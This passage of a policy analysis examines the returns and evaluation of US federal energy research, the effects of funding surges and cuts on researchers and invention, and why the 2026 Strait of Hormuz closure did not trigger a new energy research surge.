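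The crisis budgets helped pay for these successes. The department funded the compressor work in 1978–81 and the ballast work in 1977–83. But the three projects together cost less than 1 percent of the roughly $1.7 billion it spent on efficiency research in fiscal 1978–81 alone, so a much smaller programme could have afforded them.

Because managers did not know in advance which projects would succeed, the committee argued for a varied portfolio that included some failures. But some failures cost far more than others. The department spent $30 million on a gas-fired heat pump that never reached the market, and more than $530 million on two alternative car engines before abandoning them. Small early projects let the department try many ideas for the cost of one large failure.

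### How reliable are the dollar figures?

The Department of Energy often overstated its results. According to GAO, members of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office had questioned whether the department's applied research was worth the money, and in 1995 the department responded with a report on 61 successful technologies. The committee found that the department's evaluations used inconsistent and sometimes unrealistic assumptions. It accepted only a third of the benefit the department claimed for gas from coal seams.

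The largest doubtful claim concerned DOE-2, a computer program that predicts how much energy a building will use. The department credited it with about $90 billion in savings, three times the committee's total for all the efficiency cases. The claim relied partly on a survey of 3,000 people, of whom only 2.6 percent replied. It also included savings from windows and lamps that designers had tested in the program, although the department claimed those savings separately. The committee judged the program useful, especially for writing building codes, but refused to estimate its savings.

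The committee's estimates have weaknesses too. The committee's rule was to value saved electricity at the wholesale price, because using less power does not reduce the fixed cost of local wires. But it valued the refrigerator savings at the price households paid and the ballast savings at the price businesses paid. In the refrigerator example, halving the price of electricity to 4 cents cuts the net saving from $274 to about $95. The $85 compressor cost probably biases the estimate downward.

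Discounting would also reduce the benefits, because most of the savings came years after the research. At 7 percent a year, an average gap of about seven and a half years between spending and benefit would eliminate the surplus on the later fossil programmes. The efficiency programme would still show a surplus with a gap of about 20 years. Before discounting, it would roughly break even if the estimate of its benefits were four times too high.

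The conclusion that efficiency research paid off is therefore fairly secure. The case for the later fossil programmes is much weaker if only economic benefits are counted.

Neither result shows that the government spent the right amount. The committee declined to recommend a budget or to compare the two programmes' returns in detail. It also did not ask what the same money could have achieved in other fields, or if taxpayers had kept it. The average return on past research is weak evidence of what additional spending would have returned, since doubling the efficiency budget might have produced another electronic ballast or another failed engine.

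### What happened after 2000?

Some of the conditions for using the department's "options" were later met. The committee thought that converting coal directly into liquid fuel would need long-term oil prices above $45 a barrel, and possibly much higher. Oil stayed above $45 for most of the decade after 2005. China's Shenhua company opened a direct conversion plant in 2008, but no American company did. The committee also saw a very significant security option in a partnership with carmakers to develop an 80-mile-per-gallon family car. The government ended the partnership in 2002, before any such car went on sale.

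The study also leaves out whatever the eastern shale project contributed to the later gas boom, because it counts benefits only through 2005. Stopping that early can miss a large success, and it can just as easily lead to overrating an option that nobody takes up.

### What did later evaluations change?

Congress next wanted a way to judge research before its results were known. The National Research Council's *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE (Phase One)* (2005) adapted the benefits matrix for this purpose. It replaced the separate column for options with scenarios, because the value of a technology such as an efficient lamp depends on what electricity will cost. A technology that pays only when oil is expensive has a high value in one scenario and little or none in the others.

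In a 2007 follow-up, the National Academies weighted possible benefits by their probability. If a technology would be worth $1 billion and federal funding raises its chance of success from 20 to 30 percent, the expected gain is $100 million. These assumptions are easier to challenge than a uniform five-year delay, but someone still has to estimate both probabilities. The National Academies still counted whether a private company would have done the work anyway among the "thorny issues" in evaluating such programmes.

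The wind and solar studies went back to evaluating past results, using a method by Ruegg and Jordan. The method built on the committee's approach but had no separate category for options, and it extended this kind of accounting to fields that the 2001 study had left out.

The Department of Energy later published an evaluation of its research on heating, cooling, water heating and appliances. It covered advanced refrigeration again, along with an improved oil burner for home heating. The evaluators interviewed people who knew the technologies and estimated both energy savings and the health benefits of cleaner air.

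## How do sudden rises and cuts in funding affect researchers and invention?

Economists have good evidence that more public research money leads to more inventions and more trained scientists, usually after several years. They have much less evidence on the effects of funding volatility, meaning large year-to-year changes in a budget as distinct from its average level. Energy research in the 1980s suffered from both a lower budget and a rapid fall, so the decline in energy research alone can't show which did more harm. The best study of how cuts affect researchers is about military funding for universities, not energy funding.

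### A steady budget and a spike

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each year's research yields the square root of that year's spending. Spending 4 yields 2, and spending 16 yields only 4. Returns diminish in this way if managers fund the best projects first and skilled people are in short supply. Here are three budgets over ten years:

| Budget | Total spent | Calculation | Total yield |
|---|---|---|---|
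| 10 a year for ten years | 100 | 10 × √10 | 31.6 |
| 30 a year for three years, then 10 spread evenly over seven | 100 | 3 × √30 + 7 × √1.43 | 24.8 |
| 3 a year for ten years | 30 | 10 × √3 | 17.3 |

The spike yields 22 percent less than the same money spent evenly. A steady budget of about 6.15 a year would have matched it, so the uneven timing wastes nearly 39 of the 100. The spike still yields 43 percent more than a steady 3 a year. If only public alarm will persuade a legislature to spend more than 3, the spike produces more research than the legislature would otherwise have funded, but the extra 70 buys only 7.5 more units of yield.

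The actual energy budget was much less uneven than this. Under the same formula, federal energy research funding from fiscal 1970 to 1990, in 2005 dollars, yields only about 2 percent less than the same total spread evenly over the 21 years. It yields 37 percent more than funding held at the 1973 level for all 21 years, but uses about twice as much money.

If volatility seriously damaged energy research, the cause was probably something the formula leaves out. The formula treats each year separately, so it ignores any harm from hiring a research team in January and dismissing it in December. Funding for individual programmes, especially renewable energy, also rose and fell much more than the total. A doctorate in science or engineering takes five or six years, so a student who started one in 1977, when funding was rising fast, would have finished in 1982 or 1983, during the deepest cuts.

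The formula also leaves out how earlier results affect later work. A discovery made in a year of heavy spending can make later work easier, but researchers in a crowded field can also use up the easy inventions early. The economist David Popp tried to measure both effects.

### Prices, patents and diminishing returns

Popp (1999), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, counted American patents in 22 energy technologies from 1970 onwards. Half of the technologies supply energy, such as solar power, and half save it, such as systems that reuse waste heat from factories. He dated each patent by its application date, which is closer to when the research was done than the grant date. He left out patents held by foreigners and by government agencies because he wanted to know how American companies and private inventors responded to prices and federal spending.

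He used each technology's share of all patents rather than the raw count, because overall patenting by Americans fell by more than 40 percent between 1971 and 1985 and then recovered. He then related these shares to energy prices, federal research spending and the usefulness of earlier inventions, which he measured by citations. A patent lists the earlier patents it builds on, so if inventors seldom cite the energy patents of a particular year, that year's work probably gave them little to build on.

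Patenting in most of the energy technologies Popp studied jumped during the oil crises. But it peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices did not peak until 1981. If prices alone drove patenting, it should have stayed high for several more years. Popp also doubted that waning political support explained the decline, because patenting began to fall under Carter, when federal support for energy research was highest. He concluded that returns to research were diminishing because inventors had already made many of the easier improvements and newer patents gave others less to build on.

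The final version of Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002) found that both energy prices and the quality of existing knowledge strongly affected patenting. It estimated a long-run elasticity of about 0.35, meaning that a 10 percent rise in energy prices would eventually raise energy's share of patents by about 3.5 percent. More than half of that response came within five years. His 2005 review article, "Lessons from Patents", also stressed that inventors respond quickly to prices and that returns within a field diminish over time.

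These results suggest that the 1981 cuts alone did not end the boom in invention, since patenting had already begun to fall. They also suggest that the last billion dollars of the surge bought less than the first. But patents are a poor measure of some of this work. A coal plant that never opened may have produced no patents, and most of the engineers who tested solar panels in the field produced none. Popp measured how much private inventors patented, which can't settle whether the government should have kept its own laboratories at full strength.

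### Who does the extra work?

A funder with a suddenly larger budget can get more work from people already in the field, attract people from other fields or train new ones. Dugoua and Gerarden (2023) compared the three in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, using the patent records of 873,256 people who had worked on generating electricity. They examined what those people did when natural gas became more expensive. Expensive gas makes solar, wind and nuclear power more competitive, so companies have more reason to improve them.

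Dugoua and Gerarden needed price changes unrelated to clean energy research, and the shale boom caused a large one. Gas became much cheaper in North America in 2009 but not elsewhere, because there was too little capacity to ship it abroad. This let them compare inventors whose employers operated mainly in North America with those whose employers operated in other rich countries.

The table gives their results for clean electricity, which they define to include nuclear power. The second column covers 1990–2019. The last column shows their forecast of who would produce the extra patents over ten years if gas prices rose 54 percent and stayed there, roughly the effect of a carbon price of $51 a tonne.

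| Inventor's background | Share of clean patents (%) | Effect of a 10% rise in gas prices over three years | Share of extra patents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already patenting in clean electricity | 46 | 5–6% more patents each | 71 |
| New to patenting | 32 | 6% more entrants | 23 |
| Patents outside energy | 19 | No clear effect | −1 |
| Patents in fossil fuels, biomass or efficient combustion | 4 | 5% more entrants | 7 |

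Newcomers to clean electricity produced about half of the field's patents over the whole period but would account for less than 30 percent of the extra ones, with the rest coming from inventors already in the field. Few inventors work in both clean and conventional electricity. In a typical year, only 10 percent of energy inventors had recent patents in both. *Induced innovation, inventors, and the energy transition* (Dugoua and Gerarden, 2025), the published version, reaches the same conclusion about newcomers.

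This suggests that the number of people already in a field limits how much research a sudden increase in funding can buy in its first years. In the 1970s this limit was serious for solar power, which had only a tiny programme before the embargo, but much less so for reactors. The comparison is loose, because a higher gas price works by raising companies' hopes of future sales, whereas a grant pays scientists directly, which seems to be better at getting them to change subject.

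In *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026) compared the text of Department of Energy and National Science Foundation grants with the text of recipients' publications before and after the award. They did the same for similar scientists without grants. The funded scientists' work moved closer to the grant's topic. The shift was largest for ARPA-E, a Department of Energy agency set up to back risky projects, which seeks out people new to clean energy. It was smaller for general calls from the National Science Foundation.

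A funder can bring established scientists into energy if it designs its grants for that purpose, but it's hard to tell how many. Scientists who apply for an energy grant may already want to change direction, and comparing them with otherwise similar scientists can't fully account for that difference. A grant may also move someone out of another valuable field, which doesn't increase the country's total number of researchers.

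### Can a budget produce new scientists?

If a government pays for more research while the number of researchers stays fixed, laboratories compete for the same people and much of the money may go to higher salaries. The economist Austan Goolsbee raised this concern about American research spending in 1998. Training new researchers avoids this problem but takes longer.

Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues (2025) tested whether Department of Energy money increases the supply of scientists, and reported preliminary results in a set of slides, *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?* Congress may give more to technologies that are already promising, which would attract students anyway. The researchers therefore looked for chance variation in the budget. Each year the department requests a sum for each technology, and Congress usually approves a different one. The researchers predicted the approved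 sum from the request, the technology and which party controlled the White House and Congress. These predictions explained 92 to 96 percent of the variation in approved sums, and they treated most of the rest as chance.

Some of that luck came from Pete Domenici, a senator from New Mexico who had the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories in his state and a strong interest in their budgets. In fiscal 2011, Congress funded research on unconventional fossil fuels that the Department of Energy had not requested.

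The team then counted doctoral dissertations and patents that mentioned each technology. When recent funding for a technology was 10 percent higher, the numbers of dissertations and patents were each about 2 to 4 percent higher. Each extra dissertation corresponded to $3 million to $6 million of public money, and each extra patent to $1 million to $2.5 million. These figures are averages for the whole programme, so they include spending on equipment and professors as well as students.

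The slides also estimate benefits of 1.6 to 3.3 times the cost, assuming that an average patent is worth $10 million. That range seems to come from dividing the value of a patent by the cost of a dissertation. Using the slides' own cost per patent, the range would be 4 to 10 times the cost. The patent counts are also rough. In a check against official patent categories, the team's list of energy words matched only 36 percent of the energy patents, and 38 percent of the patents it matched were not energy patents.

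According to one slide, cuts at the department lead to fewer scientists and engineers. The estimates support this only if a cut reduces their number by as much as an equal rise increases it. A cut could easily have a larger effect, because a university can close a laboratory faster than it can build one. It could also have a smaller effect, because students who have started usually finish. The budget figures also begin in the late 1980s, after both the surge and the Reagan cuts.

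The 2009 economic stimulus, which gave energy research a large one-time sum, would be a more direct test of a funding spike. As of May 2025, the same team had not finished evaluating the stimulus's effect on invention.

### What happens to researchers after a cut?

The best evidence on cuts comes from the Defense Department's reductions in funding for university research. For 25 years after the Second World War, the department was one of the largest funders of American university research, and the most important in the physical sciences and engineering. Opposition to military work on campuses grew during the Vietnam War, and in 1969 Congress barred the department from paying for research without a direct military purpose. Its university funding fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. Energy research lost a similar proportion of its funding between 1979 and 1987.

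*Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) found that funding cuts led universities to have fewer scientists, award fewer doctorates and produce less research. Early-career scientists who had military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many of them went into industry.

Some of those who left became more likely to patent, and science-linked patenting in the most affected defence technologies rose at first. But this patenting declined in the long run, and fewer people with doctorates went to work for defence companies. In the civilian technologies that had depended on military research, science-linked invention also seems to have fallen, and the American lead narrowed.

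After funding cuts, companies gained experienced people at once, but the loss of students and basic research results took years to affect them. GAO reviewed the energy cuts in 1987, only six years after they began. A review that early could show which projects had stopped and whether industry had replaced them, but not what the doctoral students who were never trained would have done.

The military case is still only a proxy for energy, for several reasons:

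- The Pentagon's cuts hit university scientists. The energy cuts fell mainly on contractors, demonstration plants and engineers at federal laboratories, while basic energy science gained money.
- Military funding had lasted a generation, long enough for people to build whole careers on it. Many energy researchers had been in the field for five years or less and could more easily return to what they had done before.
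- Physicists and engineers who lost military grants in the early 1970s could apply to energy programmes, which were about to grow. Those who lost energy money in 1982 faced a different job market, with defence research expanding quickly and oil companies soon to shrink.

These differences would push an estimate in different directions, so the military results can't be used to calculate the size of the effect on energy research. The results still make it likely that younger researchers were more exposed to the cuts than established ones, and that many people who left had good jobs to go to. Their departure was a loss to the field, but not necessarily to the country.

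The Association of American Universities' *How Federal Funding Uncertainty Is Constricting Doctoral Education* attributes recent cuts in doctoral admissions to federal money that is both "declining and unpredictable", but does not separate the effects of the two. Either would give a department reason to admit fewer students. A professor who takes on a student commits to several years of support, so doubt about the next grant can matter even if the money eventually arrives. The association represents universities that rely partly on federal grants, so it has a stake in the funding it describes.

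### Was know-how lost?

People who lived through the energy cuts often say that the country lost skills it later had to rebuild. This is plausible, especially for SERI, which lost about half its staff. Former employees can accurately describe how a team was broken up, but to show that know-how was lost, a study would have to track the former staff and check whether later engineers repeated their work or made mistakes the former staff could have prevented. None of the econometric studies here does this for the energy researchers of 1981–83.

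Written results can outlast the team that produced them, as the eastern shale reports and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's solar methods did. Skill at running an unusual machine, or knowledge of why an experiment failed, is harder to write down.

### Does public money attract private money?

Public research can draw in private money by giving companies new ideas to develop. It can also displace private money if the government pays for work companies would have done anyway or hires the people they need.

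In *Reversing the Incredible Shrinking Energy R&D Budget* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2005), Daniel Kammen and Gregory Nemet found that private research tended to be higher during large federal research programmes, and called the evidence that public spending displaces private research "weak or nonexistent". They examined six programmes, from the Manhattan Project to the doubling of the health research budget around 2000. For each, they estimated how much the government spent above a baseline that grew by 4.3 percent a year, the long-run average for American research. The energy programme of 1975–82 cost $49.9 billion in 2002 dollars, of which $25.6 billion was above the baseline.

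They also found that public energy research, private energy research and energy patents had all declined since the early 1980s, and that public spending and patenting were closely correlated across several technologies. But oil prices could explain much of this. High prices led Congress to fund research and gave companies a reason to do their own, and low prices weakened both motives. Public spending and patenting could therefore be correlated even if neither affected the other.

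Fuel cells, which make electricity from hydrogen or another fuel without burning it, went against the trend. Federal funding for them fell by 17 percent while annual patents rose from 47 in 1994 to 349 in 2001. Patenting followed fuel cell companies' share prices more closely than it followed public spending. Private investors evidently became enthusiastic without a growing federal budget, though they built on decades of earlier public work, much of it for spacecraft.

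Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) dealt with the problem of common causes more carefully in *The Returns to Government R&D*. They read the history of every significant postwar change in research appropriations at five federal agencies, including the Department of Energy and its predecessors. They kept the changes that other economic events were unlikely to have caused, and followed what happened in the 15 years after each one.

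After an unexpected rise in public money for civilian research, companies spent slightly more on research themselves. After a rise in defence research money, they spent considerably more for a while and then cut back. On average, public money increased private spending rather than displacing it. Most of the extra civilian money in these episodes went to NASA, followed by the National Institutes of Health, so the result may not hold for energy. Customers can hardly tell one company's fuel or electricity from another's, so energy companies have less to gain from a new product than drug companies do.

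A company can shift its researchers from one subject to another. In *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?*, Popp and Newell found no sign that energy research drew money away from other industries. But when a company patented more in alternative energy, it tended to patent less in other fields. They attributed this to companies choosing the more profitable subject, not to a shortage of research money.

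How the government gives the money probably matters as well. According to UMass Amherst's *Cleantech Startups with Federal Funding Were More Innovative Than Others*, start-ups that received ARPA-E funding in 2010 later patented at twice the rate of similar companies. Start-ups in other government programmes had no such advantage. ARPA-E picks companies for their technical promise, so some of them might have patented more than similar companies even without its funding.

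There is less evidence on what companies do after a cut in energy research, but it points in the same direction. GAO found that in the 1980s companies mostly did not take over the abandoned federal work. Budget planners therefore take a considerable risk if they expect private money to fill the gap, especially when falling prices prompted the cut.

### How far do the benefits spread?

Patents and dissertations are only intermediate results. In *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth*, Arnaud Dyèvre (2023) looked for an effect on the wider economy, using 70 years of patents and accounts for companies listed on North American stock exchanges. He measured each company's exposure to a federal agency by how far the company's and the agency's patents fell in the same technical fields. A turbine maker, for example, would be more exposed to energy research than a drug company.

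He then used events that changed agencies' budgets for political reasons, such as wars, the space race and the 1973 oil shock. If public research helps companies, those working in the same fields as an agency should become more productive than other companies after its budget grows, relative to where they started. He found that 1 percent more exposure to public research raised a company's productivity by 0.14 to 0.21 percent, and that small companies gained most. In a second test, which relied on the chance assignment of patent applications to strict or lenient examiners, public research helped other companies about three times as much as private research did.

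The 1973 shock is one of the less convincing events in Dyèvre's design. The embargo raised the energy research budget, but it also raised manufacturers' fuel costs and oil companies' profits, and the technology of these companies was often close to the government's energy work. Dyèvre controlled for industry and location, which helps, but some of the direct effect of expensive oil may remain. His result rests on several decades of shocks to many agencies, so it is much better evidence about public research in general than about the energy programme of the 1970s.

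Inventors may also have built less on federal energy research than on most other research. Kammen and Nemet calculated that federal energy patents from 1970 to 1997 received only 68 percent as many citations as the average American patent, although Dyèvre found that inventors in an unusually wide range of fields cite publicly funded patents. Kammen and Nemet blamed private energy companies' declining interest in new technology. The diminishing returns Popp described are another possible reason. Patents for solar cells or coal processes also had few potential users once oil was cheap.

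Even successful research takes a long time to affect the economy. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that civilian research funding produced more doctorates, researchers and patents, but that a clear gain in business productivity appeared only after 8 to 15 years. They estimated an average return of 140 to 210 percent. On that schedule, money that Congress approved in 1977 would have begun to show up in productivity between 1985 and 1992, but the energy research budget had fallen by half by 1985.

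## Have later energy shocks produced the same surge?

No energy shock since 2000 has led Congress to multiply the energy research budget, as expensive oil did in the 1970s. Oil reached a record price in 2008 without setting off a surge. The two big increases since then came from an economic stimulus in 2009 and from infrastructure and climate laws in 2021 and 2022. In 2026 a war closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf, and that spring the administration asked Congress to cut civilian energy research.

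| Episode | Trigger | Federal energy research money | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–08 | Oil rises from about $30 to $147 a barrel | Stays near 1% of all federal research | Oil price collapses in late 2008 |
| 2009 | Financial crisis | About $8 billion extra, once | Most coal carbon-capture projects never operate |
| 2021–22 | Recovery from the pandemic; climate policy | $85 billion extra, once, nearly all for demonstration and deployment | Slow spending; a new government redirects part of the money |
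| 2026 | War with Iran | Administration proposes deep cuts; House bill makes smaller ones | Full-year 2027 budget still unsettled in mid-November |

### High oil prices in the 2000s

Oil peaked in July 2008 at a higher price than in 1980, even after adjusting for inflation. The United States also depended more on foreign oil than it had in the 1970s, with net imports supplying about 60 percent of its petroleum in 2005. President George W. Bush said in 2006 that America was "addicted to oil" and asked for 22 percent more money for clean energy research.

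Congress mostly used tools other than research funding. Laws in 2005 and 2007 offered tax credits and loan guarantees for energy projects, made fuel companies blend more ethanol into petrol and raised fuel economy standards. By Dooley's count, energy's share of federal research money stayed near 1 percent, so energy research did little more than keep pace with other fields. In 2007 Congress authorised ARPA-E, the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy, but gave it no money for a year and a half, by which time oil had fallen to about $40 a barrel.

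The price had climbed over five years, and no supplier had cut the country off. That may be why the increase caused less alarm than the embargo, although it cost drivers at least as much.

### The 2009 stimulus

Congress passed the stimulus in February 2009 to fight a recession. It included $3.4 billion for fossil energy, mostly to capture carbon dioxide from power stations and factories, and $2.5 billion for applied work on renewables and efficiency. The Department of Energy's Office of Science, which also funds physics, received another $1.6 billion, and ARPA-E received $400 million.

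The carbon-capture demonstrations had some of the same problems as the synthetic fuel plants. GAO found in 2021 that the department had spent nearly $684 million on eight projects at coal plants, only one of which had gone into operation. That project, in Texas, earned money by supplying carbon dioxide to an oil field, and its owners shut it down in 2020 when oil prices fell. A later owner restarted it in 2023. Two of the three projects at factories were working.

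Congress did not repeat the stimulus. Oil rose above $100 a barrel again in 2011 and stayed near that level for more than three years, but automatic spending cuts in 2013 reduced funding for most federal research.

Schuelke-Leech (2014), in *Volatility in federal funding of energy R&D*, found that federal funding for energy research between 2000 and 2012 was very volatile, both for whole fields such as coal and nuclear power and for narrower subjects such as carbon capture and nuclear waste reprocessing. She suggested that this volatility might be as much of a problem as the overall level of funding. Her period includes the stimulus, however, and a large one-time payment makes a budget more volatile even if nobody cuts the regular programmes.

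### The laws of 2021 and 2022

The infrastructure law of November 2021 had support from both parties. The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, which contained most of the new climate policy, passed with only Democratic votes. High oil prices were not the main reason for either law. The infrastructure law passed before Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed oil above $120 a barrel, and Democrats had been planning the climate measures since 2021.

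The infrastructure law approved money for several years at once, which should have protected the funding from annual budget fights. But the Department of Energy had trouble spending so much, partly because it had too few staff, according to the EFI Foundation's *Is DOE Open for Business?* (2026). Billions of dollars were therefore still unspent when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

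Little of that money went out in his first year. The department reviewed more than 20,000 grants and ended several hundred of them. Ross, McDonald and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Takeaways from the U.S. Department of Energy's FY 2027 Budget Hearings* that by April 2026 the department had told more than 80 percent of recipients that it would keep or modify their awards. In the first three months of 2026, its announcements of new funding exceeded the total for all of 2025 by 42 percent, by the EFI Foundation's count.

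Congress, meanwhile, used the 2026 budget law to move $5.16 billion that the department had not yet committed to new purposes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration*. Nearly $3.5 billion of it came from programmes to capture carbon dioxide, pull it from the air or pipe it away, and $1.28 billion from a programme to keep existing nuclear plants open. The largest share, $3.1 billion, went to demonstrating advanced reactors. Congress had approved several years of money in advance, which carried the programme into a new presidency, but any money still uncommitted by then was easy to redirect.

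### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026. Until then, about 20 million barrels of oil a day had passed through the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Hormuz and the Energy Transition*. That is about a fifth of the world's supply and more than four times the output Iran lost in the 1979 revolution. Pipelines could reroute some of it. By 12 March, tanker traffic had almost stopped.

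The price of Brent crude, the international benchmark, has swung widely since:

| Date in 2026 | Brent price per barrel | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Briefly above $130 | Few ships passing through the strait |
| Mid-June | $87 | Iran and the United States agree in principle to reopen it |
| 9 September | $101 | Largest wave of attacks on shipping since the war began |
| 2 December | $95 | Iran resumes attacks after a calmer autumn |

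The first two prices come from Storrow (2026), in *EVs are winners in the Iran war. So is US oil*, and the September price from Somasekhar (2026), in *Brent crude oil rises above $100 a barrel*.

At the start of December the strait was open but dangerous. Gulf oil exports in November were above 80 percent of their pre-war level, and prices fell sharply that month, according to AsiaOne's *Oil extends rally as mounting attacks on Gulf shipping raise supply concerns* (2026). Then several tankers struck mines, and Brent gained more than $4 in a day. Analysts at the bank ING still thought much higher prices unlikely and expected a growing surplus of oil in 2027.

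Oil prices rose by a much smaller percentage than in 1973–74. Bob McNally, an energy adviser to George W. Bush, told Storrow that the 1970s shock was a price rise that "sticks and you can't do anything about it".

### Energy research in the 2027 budget

The administration published its budget request for fiscal 2027 in early April, close to the peak in oil prices. The table gives figures for the main energy programmes, in millions of dollars, from the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The first row includes some grants to states as well as research.

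| Programme | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House bill | House bill compared with 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewables, efficiency and critical minerals | 3,033 | 1,122 | 1,850 | −39 |
| Nuclear fission | 1,785 | 1,534 | 1,800 | +1 |
| Fossil fuels and geothermal | 787 | 676 | 700 | −11 |
| ARPA-E | 350 | 200 | 300 | −14 |
| Total of these four | 5,955 | 3,532 | 4,650 | −22 |
| Basic energy sciences | 2,678 | 2,146 | 2,780 | +4 |
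| Fusion | 806 | 755 | 800 | −1 |

The request would have cut the first four programmes by a combined 41 percent. The request may overstate the planned cuts to nuclear and fossil energy, because the administration also wanted to move $3.5 billion of unspent infrastructure money to what it called "baseload power", including coal, gas and nuclear plants. The administration wanted another $1.2 billion for a new office for artificial intelligence and quantum computing, which the House bill did not fund.

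The US Department of Energy proposed cutting the National Laboratory of the Rockies, the former SERI, by about $264 million, or 52 percent, to roughly $244 million, according to PV Tech's *US DOE proposes 52% cut to National Laboratory of the Rockies funding* (2026). Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory faced a cut of about 20 percent, and Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Argonne faced similar ones.

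Officials must have prepared most of the request before the fighting began, so it shouldn't be read as a response to the war. A year earlier they had proposed an even larger cut to the same laboratory, 72 percent, and the Federation of American Scientists thought the laboratory could lose up to a third of its staff as a result. Congress rejected most of the cuts proposed for 2026. The law that Trump signed on 23 January reduced the department's total budget by only 1.4 percent, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). It cut funding for solar research by 31 percent and wind by 27 percent, and increased funding for geothermal by 27 percent.

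The laboratory has so far laid off far fewer people than in 1981, when it lost about half its staff. It dismissed 114 employees in May 2025, well before the war. But funding from Congress does not fully protect it. In fiscal 2025 the department moved more than $1 billion away from core clean energy programmes such as solar, wind and vehicles, contrary to the instructions that accompanied the budget.

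Congress's own bills are a better test of the war's effect. The first full budget after the 1973 embargo began less than nine months later and raised energy research funding by 64 percent after inflation. Fiscal 2027 began about seven months after the attack on Iran. The House bill for that year, written while the strait was largely closed, would cut the four applied programmes by 22 percent.

Congress had not settled the final sums by mid-November. On 1 September it passed a stopgap bill to fund the government through 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Such bills normally continue the previous year's rates. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft of the energy budget on 12 November.

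### Why was there no surge in 2026?

One explanation is that the United States no longer fears an oil embargo as it did in the 1970s. It was the world's largest oil producer by the late 2010s and is now the largest exporter of petroleum products and natural gas. High prices hurt its drivers but enrich its oil companies, and the government can respond to a shortage by encouraging more drilling. Members of both parties pressed the energy secretary, Chris Wright, about petrol prices at the April hearings, so the shock did matter politically, but it did not revive the old worry about where the country would get its fuel.

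A second explanation is political. The Breakthrough Journal's *The Iran War Underscores the Need for Bipartisan Energy Policy* (2026) argues that both parties supported a broad mix of energy technologies from the 1970s until climate change became central to Democratic energy policy and Republicans came to see wind and solar as part of a climate agenda. The April hearings fit this account. Republicans blamed high energy costs on subsidies for wind and solar and the early closure of other power plants, while Democrats blamed cancelled grants and cuts to efficiency programmes. Both parties supported nuclear power, the applied programme that the House bill protects.

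The article overstates the old consensus, since the Reagan administration also singled out renewables for deep cuts. Polarization explains which programmes lose funding better than it explains total spending. A Congress that disagreed only about solar power could have spent much more on reactors, geothermal energy and synthetic fuel.

The third explanation is that governments can now buy alternatives. Solar power was the world's fastest-growing source of energy in 2025, and electric vehicles made up a quarter of new car sales. China's exports of electric vehicles rose 73 percent in the first five months of 2026. In 1973 solar panels were far too expensive, so a government that wanted solar electricity had to fund research first.

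The Department of Energy used this argument when it requested no money for solar, wind and hydrogen research in 2026, saying the technologies were mature enough to rely on private capital. The Federation of American Scientists reasonably objected that hydrogen is not, and that the department still funded nuclear, coal and gas technologies that are more mature. Officials also applied their rule about mature technologies unevenly in the 1980s, and in both periods reactors got more funding than the rule alone would suggest. Some uses of oil, especially diesel and jet fuel, also lack ready substitutes.

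None of these explanations fits the 2000s, when the country imported huge amounts of oil, Congress could still pass a bipartisan energy law, and solar power was expensive. The oil price rose fivefold without producing a surge in research. Expectations may matter more. Officials in the 1970s thought oil would keep getting scarcer, which made a long research programme look like a sound investment. In 2026 traders already expected a glut.

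A crisis also creates competing claims on public money. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that in many countries the closure raised borrowing costs and increased demand for help with energy bills. People want that help within weeks, and research cannot provide it that quickly.

### Do jumps in research budgets last?

In *The politics of federal R&D*, a 2015 Brookings Institution study, Valdivia and Clark examined agency budgets across the federal government from 1976 to 2015. They used the theory of punctuated equilibrium, which holds that policy usually changes in small steps with an occasional leap. They concluded that leaps in research spending are rare and do not last, because budgets eventually return to their long-term trend.

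Their main example is the National Institutes of Health, whose budget doubled between 1999 and 2003. By 2015 its purchasing power had fallen almost to its level before the doubling. The students who entered biomedical science during the boom finished their training as the money levelled off, and many spent years in temporary research posts. Their other example is the Apollo programme, which could not keep its funding even after six moon landings. They advise agencies to seek slow, steady growth and stop campaigning for sudden increases.

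The paper's examples are more convincing than its statistics. It measures kurtosis, which is high when a series combines many small changes with a few extreme ones. The paper treats a high value as a sign that leaps were scarce, but extreme changes usually push it up. The Department of Energy's research budget had a kurtosis of 6.3, compared with 3 for a normal bell curve, so it probably had more extreme swings than the paper suggests. The data also start in 1976, so they miss the first part of the energy surge.

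A programme's funding can return to trend whether or not its work is finished. Apollo's budget fell partly because the programme had done what Congress paid for. Energy research lost most of its funding increase with much of its work unfinished, though its funding stayed above the 1973 level.

### ARPA-E

Several institutions created during energy crises, including SERI, have lasted, though often with new purposes. In 2005 Congress created an office to guarantee loans for new energy technology. Now called the Office of Energy Dominance Financing, it has cancelled or restructured tens of billions of dollars in earlier commitments and now favours plants that can run at any time. The office still has support from both parties.

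ARPA-E, which Congress modelled on the military research agency DARPA, has kept closer to its original task of backing risky ideas. Almost from the start, it had to secure funding without a crisis. After receiving $400 million from the stimulus, it got no regular funding for fiscal 2010 and $180 million for 2011. The first Trump administration proposed closing it four years in a row, but Congress raised its budget from $306 million in 2017 to $427 million in 2021.

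Congress ordered a review of ARPA-E in 2020, and the National Academies published it in August 2026. *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026) reports the review's main figures. ARPA-E has given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects, or about $2.5 million each. At least 173 companies have grown out of these projects and raised $15.2 billion from private investors. The reviewers strongly endorsed the agency, mainly because its grants fund tests of whether an idea works before investors with more money take over.

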